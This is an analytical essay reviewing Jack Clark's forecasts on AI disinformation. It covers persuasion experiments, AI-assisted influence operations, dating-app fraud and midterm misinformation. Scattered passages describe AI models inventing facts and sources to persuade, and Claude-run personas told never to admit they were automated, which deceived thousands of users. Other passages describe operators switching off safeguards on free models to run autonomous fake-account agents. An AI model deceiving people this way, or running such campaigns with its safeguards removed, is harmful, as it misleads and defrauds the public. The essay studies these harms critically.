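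For the last task, changing people's views, CSET surveyed readers. The share opposed to sanctions on China doubled after readers saw five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and humans selected. Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) reports a different figure, which the researchers gave at a public event: readers were 50% more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. The two figures may describe different comparisons, and neither is very informative without the starting share. Micah Musser, one of the researchers, said nobody knew how long the effect would last.

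A writer for The Next Web thought the research was strong but the press coverage was badly exaggerated, arguing that persuading an undecided person usually takes more than a tweet with no intelligent source behind it (TNW, 2021). CSET, however, considered its results a low estimate because a real operator would have more resources and fewer scruples. Both points seem right. CSET had good evidence that GPT-3 could save propagandists work, but much weaker evidence about how the messages would affect readers.

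### Arguments written by Claude

Clark is listed fifth among the six authors on *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published on 9 April 2024. The team chose 28 subjects on which few people have settled views, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for and against each. Human writers and several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote arguments of about 250 words for these claims. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated their support again. Three people judged each argument.

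The human arguments changed people's views most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model tested, was not statistically significant. Newer generations of Claude were more persuasive than older ones. The instructions that worked best let the model invent facts and sources.

Most participants didn't change their opinions or changed them by only one point. The human writers competed for a bonus but were not professional persuaders, and the study used subjects on which opinions should shift easily. Clark and his co-authors acknowledged these limits and said that some people may have reported a change because they thought the experimenters wanted one. The study is decent evidence that models were catching up with ordinary writers, but it doesn't show that models could change people's minds about abortion or immigration.

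A year later, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, complained that many persuasion studies really test whether an AI can write as well as a person. His own study was open to much the same complaint, since it compared single written arguments. He preferred a new experiment in which 1,242 Americans took a quiz with money at stake. Some answered alone, while others chatted by text with a human or AI persuader who tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned bonuses for succeeding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the humans at steering people towards both right and wrong answers.

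Clark headed the item "Superpersuasion is here" and wrote that "the things people worry about keep on happening". The headline seems too strong, because steering quiz answers better than paid members of the public is very different from having an irresistible influence on political beliefs. Clark himself reported that people paired with the AI became harder to persuade as the quiz went on, which fits poorly with the headline.

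### Political persuasion in conversation

The largest experiments tested political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The largest shift in opinion was 11.76 points, produced by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

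Conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, so the earlier tests with static text probably understated what newer systems could do. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month, which partly answers Musser's question about how long the effect of conversations lasts.

The researchers also looked for what made the models persuasive. Giving models personal information about their audience added only 0.43 points on average. That counts against the part of the 2018 warning that relied on messages tailored to individual voters, although a campaign might have better data. Telling models to use facts and evidence helped more, raising the persuasive effect from 8.34 points to 10.60. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

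Special training helped smaller models most. The team used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. This raised a free model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model from the previous year.

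Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 422* that even if AI companies control persuasion in their best models, people will be able to turn free models into good persuaders. He expected this ability to spread. The result for the small model supports him, though someone still has to collect the conversations and train the predictor, which is a real burden for an amateur but a minor one for a government.

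Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models on 19,145 people across two experiments. In the first, conducted in August 2025, participants watched an unrelated video, watched an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or talked to a chatbot. The advertisement raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The chatbots also did better at arguing against a $15 minimum wage, but that comparison relied on an adjusted figure from an earlier study because a technical fault hid the advertisement.

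Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok was the least. The instruction to use facts, which had worked well for Hackenburg's team, made no overall difference here and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. All the chatbots in the first experiment agreed to argue the assigned side every time. In 2024, Anthropic said its policies barred using Claude for political campaigning, but such a rule is hard to enforce when a single conversation looks like an ordinary debate.

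People's views of candidates may be harder to shift than their views on policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### From a survey to a campaign

In all of these experiments, researchers recruited people who agreed to read a story or talk to a chatbot, usually for money, and no opponent argued back. A propagandist has to find accounts that platforms will not remove, get the message in front of people and hold their attention. The experiments did not test these steps, which could easily matter more than the quality of the writing.

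Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, and 40% of that shift lasts a month. If 1% of voters talk to it, the average shift across all voters after a month is 10 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.04 points. The figure would be much larger if the chatbot were an assistant that people already used. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors might gain control of systems people rely on for political information.

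Opinion surveys can also miss what a campaign is trying to do. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain point out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation during the 2016 US election, wanted to entrench existing views rather than change them. Other campaigns may produce so much noise that people stop listening. Either kind of campaign could succeed without a survey finding any change of opinion. Where opinions do change, the surveys don't show whether anyone votes differently.

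A direct test would mean releasing AI-written disinformation to the public and measuring the damage. Clark and his co-authors at Anthropic rejected that as unacceptably dangerous and unethical, so evidence about real campaigns has to come from the people who uncover them.

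## The misuse that followed and Clark's revised assessment

In *Import AI 217*, published a month before the 2020 US presidential election, Clark described two political deepfakes made by domestic campaigners. Phil Ehr, a House candidate in Florida, released an advertisement in which a synthetic version of Congressman Matt Gaetz insults the QAnon conspiracy theory, praises Barack Obama and says he is voting for Joe Biden. Ehr then tells viewers that they have just watched a deepfake and asks them to imagine what Vladimir Putin is doing. The campaign group Change the Ref made the other, which recreates a dead victim of the Parkland school shooting to urge people to vote.

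Clark thought Ehr's advertisement was a dangerous waste of money and attention that added to online misinformation and lowered trust in media. Yet Ehr was offering a crude version of the public education that Clark had recommended to Congress a year earlier.

Synthetic media played only a small part in that election, and the false claims of stolen votes that followed did not need AI to spread. Ehr admitted within the advertisement that he had used a deepfake, so even that was a poor example of the deception Clark had warned about.

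Two years later, Clark (2022) had a broader worry. In *Import AI 304*, he used the phrase "reality collapse" while writing about Make-A-Video, a Facebook system that turns a short written description into a short video. Facebook's researchers trained it on 2.3 billion captioned images and taught it movement from uncaptioned videos, so they did not need a huge collection of captioned video. Clark expected that everyone would soon generate text, music and video to their own taste. He thought people could then live in their own fantasies and would lose some of their grip on a shared reality.

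Unlike the forgeries Clark warned about in 2018, this does not require anyone to lie. A provenance label would have little effect on a viewer who knows that a video is synthetic and prefers it anyway. The idea is also harder to test, because Clark gave no date and no way to measure a shared reality, and he called the implications "vast and unknowable". People had also split into separate media audiences long before software could make video for them.

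### What Clark conceded in 2024

In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back at the misuses that OpenAI had listed when it announced GPT-2. All of them had happened, he wrote, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The misuses he and his colleagues had thought imminent and significant turned out to be further away and, he thought, "at least so far, less significant". People were using AI for these malicious purposes, he wrote, "but the internet still has integrity".

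Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably generating low-grade content to make money, a use OpenAI had not listed. He saw this as a consequence of putting AI into an online economy that already paid for such material, and did not class it as malicious.

Few people who make public forecasts revisit them so frankly. Clark's verdict is mostly an impression, though, since he gave no counts of fake articles, no fraud losses and no estimate of how much spam was machine-written. OpenAI had not put a scale or a date on its list in 2019 either, so there was little to score it against. The closest to a dated forecast was Clark's remark to a journalist that the technology would mature in one or two years, which by his later account was too early.

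### Why the forecast ran early

Clark's most useful explanation is that he and his colleagues had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, meaning a group with similar skill and resources. Few such groups exist, even among intelligence agencies. Abuse at scale did not happen until the tools were very easy to use. Those tools were ChatGPT and Claude.ai for text, and for images a website that produced synthetic faces and later the image generator Stable Diffusion.

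This points to a gap in the economic argument of 2018 and 2019, which included the labour a machine would save but not the labour of running it. Someone who wanted propaganda from GPT-2 had to install it, perhaps fine-tune it, and discard the stories that drifted off topic, so many people would have found it easier to write the lies themselves.

Clark also thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its claims. For example, it had warned that people would use the model to impersonate others online but had not tested whether they could. He made an exception for the comparison of synthetic and real news stories, which he thought had given the discussion some factual basis.

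He also regretted the reaction to the staged release. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies, because people saw OpenAI break with custom and wanted to prove it wrong. This is plausible, since the Grover team built its own system after OpenAI refused it full access. But the number of copies matters less for misuse than when the first good one becomes available. An immediate release would have led to fewer copies because everyone would already have had the original.

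The last explanation was the falling cost of training. To be conservative, Clark doubled a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 to $100,000, and doubled the $250 he gave for 2024 to $500. He concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade.

A 200-fold fall over five years is a price drop of about 65% a year. If that rate held, a group with a hundredth of the original budget could train an equivalent model after ln(100) / (ln(200) / 5) years, or about four years and four months. In October 2022 Clark had reported that the start-up Mosaic could train a model of roughly GPT-2's size for about $2,000, a figure that fits the trend reasonably well.

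But this is the cost of matching an old model. The newest models still cost millions when Clark wrote about Mosaic, so a developer that withholds its best model can keep most people from getting it for a while. The trend shows that such control is temporary rather than impossible.

### The policy lessons

Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often predict what others will eventually do with it, but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He thought they also rely too much on what they and their colleagues could do, which is a bad guide to what other people around the world will do. He considered this a serious problem when someone uses an imagined risk to justify a current policy.

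He therefore wanted to argue for a few ideas that would be good in any future, and to avoid policies designed for only one. He was especially wary of giving governments new powers, because they seldom give them up. He increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make large open-source models harder to deploy, pause AI development worldwide, or set up new agencies that developers would have to satisfy. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, because he thought it had discouraged the building of reactors.

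Such rules would have applied to a company Clark co-founded, so he had an interest in this conclusion. But he also wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, and he was unsure that anyone had worked out its cost. His argument from poor timing to restraint also has a weakness. OpenAI was early about GPT-2, but forecasters who cannot time a risk may be late for the next one, and a government that waits for proof may then have no time to act. Clark's argument is a better case for rules that are easy to revise than for having few rules.

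The GPT-2 announcement in 2019 had asked governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically, and to measure how capable the systems were becoming. In his review, Clark was still confident that this was a good idea. He had since argued for more funding for NIST, the US standards agency, and for outside testing of AI systems. He had also helped two teams at Anthropic produce evidence for the public. Much disagreement about AI policy comes from different assumptions about how fast particular abilities will improve, and measurement can settle some of it.

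Two issues later, in *Import AI 377*, Clark covered VALL-E 2, a Microsoft system that could imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft said it had no plans to release the system, but Clark expected someone to use the capability soon anyway, because showing that something can be done may spread a technology more than the original research does. He thought voice cloning would have many good uses but would "further deepen" the reality collapse. In January 2024, a political consultant had already sent New Hampshire voters automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary.

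### Influence operations since the review

Researchers had made a mistake similar to OpenAI's. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) write that when generative AI became widely available, specialists expected more sophisticated influence operations, especially around elections. The research found instead that propagandists had become faster and more prolific.

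Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, where material stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Who ran the operation | What they made with Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| One person in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts that imitated grassroots opinion | One |
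| A French advertising agency | Articles in about 20 languages for some 70 invented news sites | Two |
| A Turkish technology company | A system for running about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | Two |
| People linked to an Iranian opposition group, the MEK | Impersonations, profiles of Iranians and synthetic spokespeople | Two |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Manuals, false personas and lists of targets | Three |
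| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Three |
| Someone linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Material for about 300 fake influencers and a false human-rights group | Three |
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts for a daily radio operation | Four |
| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Not rated |

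Most of the material drew little or no genuine response. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles, but few real people seem to have reacted to them. Material reached the widest audiences where state media already had listeners and viewers. AI had made the writing easier, but getting attention was still hard, so Clark's description "less significant" holds up fairly well for influence operations.

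The evidence supports his point about ease of use even more strongly. The operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts with a script named "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines and three detailed stories at a time. The Iranian state bodies used foreign phone numbers and location-hiding software to reach a commercial product that Anthropic blocks in Iran, rather than trying to build their own system. None of the nine operations used Anthropic's most capable classes of model.

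The cases fit less well with Clark's distinction between malicious use and content made for money. The French network changed its politics depending on who paid and designed its articles to rank well in search engines. In Kenya, operators used the same workflow to praise a minister and promote retail brands. Both groups treated disinformation as another kind of marketing work, and the financial incentives that filled the web with low-grade text also encouraged propaganda.

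An operation in a low category can also do serious harm. People linked to the MEK had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those contacts were unaware they were talking to an AI-assisted account. OpenAI had listed this kind of online impersonation in 2019 but never tested it. The group also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran and sorted its targets by details such as city, occupation and arrest history. The operation reached few people, but reach is a poor measure of the harm such a profile could do to someone living under the Iranian government.

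Propaganda can also be useful without changing minds. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) describe a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Because the campaign mostly aims to change what people talk about, the researchers tracked its stories through social media and into Google searches. This tests such a campaign better than an opinion survey would, but it measures the whole campaign rather than AI's part in it.

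DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, takes a similar view of the evidence to Clark's. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns affect public opinion remains an open question. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) had noted in *Generative propaganda* that laboratory studies supported the worry about AI propaganda in principle, but that AI's usefulness to real propagandists was still hard to establish.

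### Fraud

Clark's 2024 verdict looks weakest on fraud. A studio in China used Claude to help build more than 20 dating apps and to write to their users, who believed everyone on the service was human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of up to 94 per person. Users paid for extra messages and matches, and the personas had instructions never to admit they were automated.

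The studio mixed real people into the same feed, about one for every three personas. It paid them to do the few tasks that software could not do convincingly, such as making video calls and following users on social media, which helped to persuade doubters. Another AI model drafted their replies, so they only had to tap one of three suggestions.

This is close to what Clark and his co-authors predicted in 2018, when they argued that AI would remove the trade-off between generic deception, which takes little effort, and personal deception, which takes a lot. It also shows why AI may be better suited to fraud than to propaganda. A fraudster can profit from a small number of lonely people, found here through the app, without having to compete for a large audience as a propagandist does.

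Phishing has also followed the 2018 forecast. A Russian-speaking espionage group automated the work of registering web addresses, sending the emails and watching for victims who fell for them. Its human operators stepped in mainly to refine the process. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used one of its platforms to take email records from at least eight. In 2018 Clark and his co-authors knew of no documented AI-based attack outside research.

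None of this gives a total for AI-enabled fraud. Anthropic did not say how much money the dating-app users lost. Statistics based on victims' complaints would also tend to miss such a case, since people who think they were talking to a human have no reason to report an AI.

### The 2026 midterm elections

In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Drozdiak (2026) reported in October that the three countries were using AI to step up disinformation before the 3 November vote. Her sources, who were independent researchers and people familiar with US intelligence, said Russia had been the most aggressive. They worried that foreign governments would use ChatGPT and Claude to plan large campaigns against the midterms, but it was not clear that anyone was doing so yet.

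On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video linked to Russia and probably made with AI falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's claims to users.

Clark's 2019 remedies did not account for this. A platform could have labelled the video or traced its origin, but someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate may never see the video or the label. The claim also comes from a product that the person uses for ordinary questions. The case shows how a fake can reach people who would have ignored it on social media. It doesn't show that anyone voted differently, and one video is weak evidence about a national election.

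Other operations sought credibility by posing as journalists and institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, describes one campaign from Iran and one from Russia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used nearly 100 articles. The Russian group ran a fake Latin American think tank with the help of people who did not know whom they were working for.

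### What the companies cannot see

An AI company can watch someone plan an influence operation and write the material before any of it appears, but Anthropic acknowledges that it loses visibility once the operation goes live. After that, it relies on public research and information from other companies. In the Malaysian case, the operator's own software recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

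Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their small reach is partly a result of its intervention and is weaker evidence of what they would have achieved undetected. The company chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to publish cases in which its safeguards worked.

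The largest gap is the use of other people's models. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes operations by Iran, China and groups in Israel that ran on free Chinese models. The operators set up hundreds of AI agents, which are programs that can use other software and complete tasks without supervision. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally prevent this. The campaigns were crude, but according to US officials they were among the first in which agents built on Chinese models handled every stage.

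Anyone can run a free model on their own computers, where its developer cannot monitor or ban them. As these models improve, careful propagandists have more reason to leave commercial services, and the companies' reports may increasingly describe the careless ones. That makes government monitoring, which Clark still recommended in 2024, more important. However, Dean Jackson said when introducing the Clemson researchers in December 2026 that the US government "may have dismantled much of its capacity" to monitor influence operations (Jackson and Hendrix).
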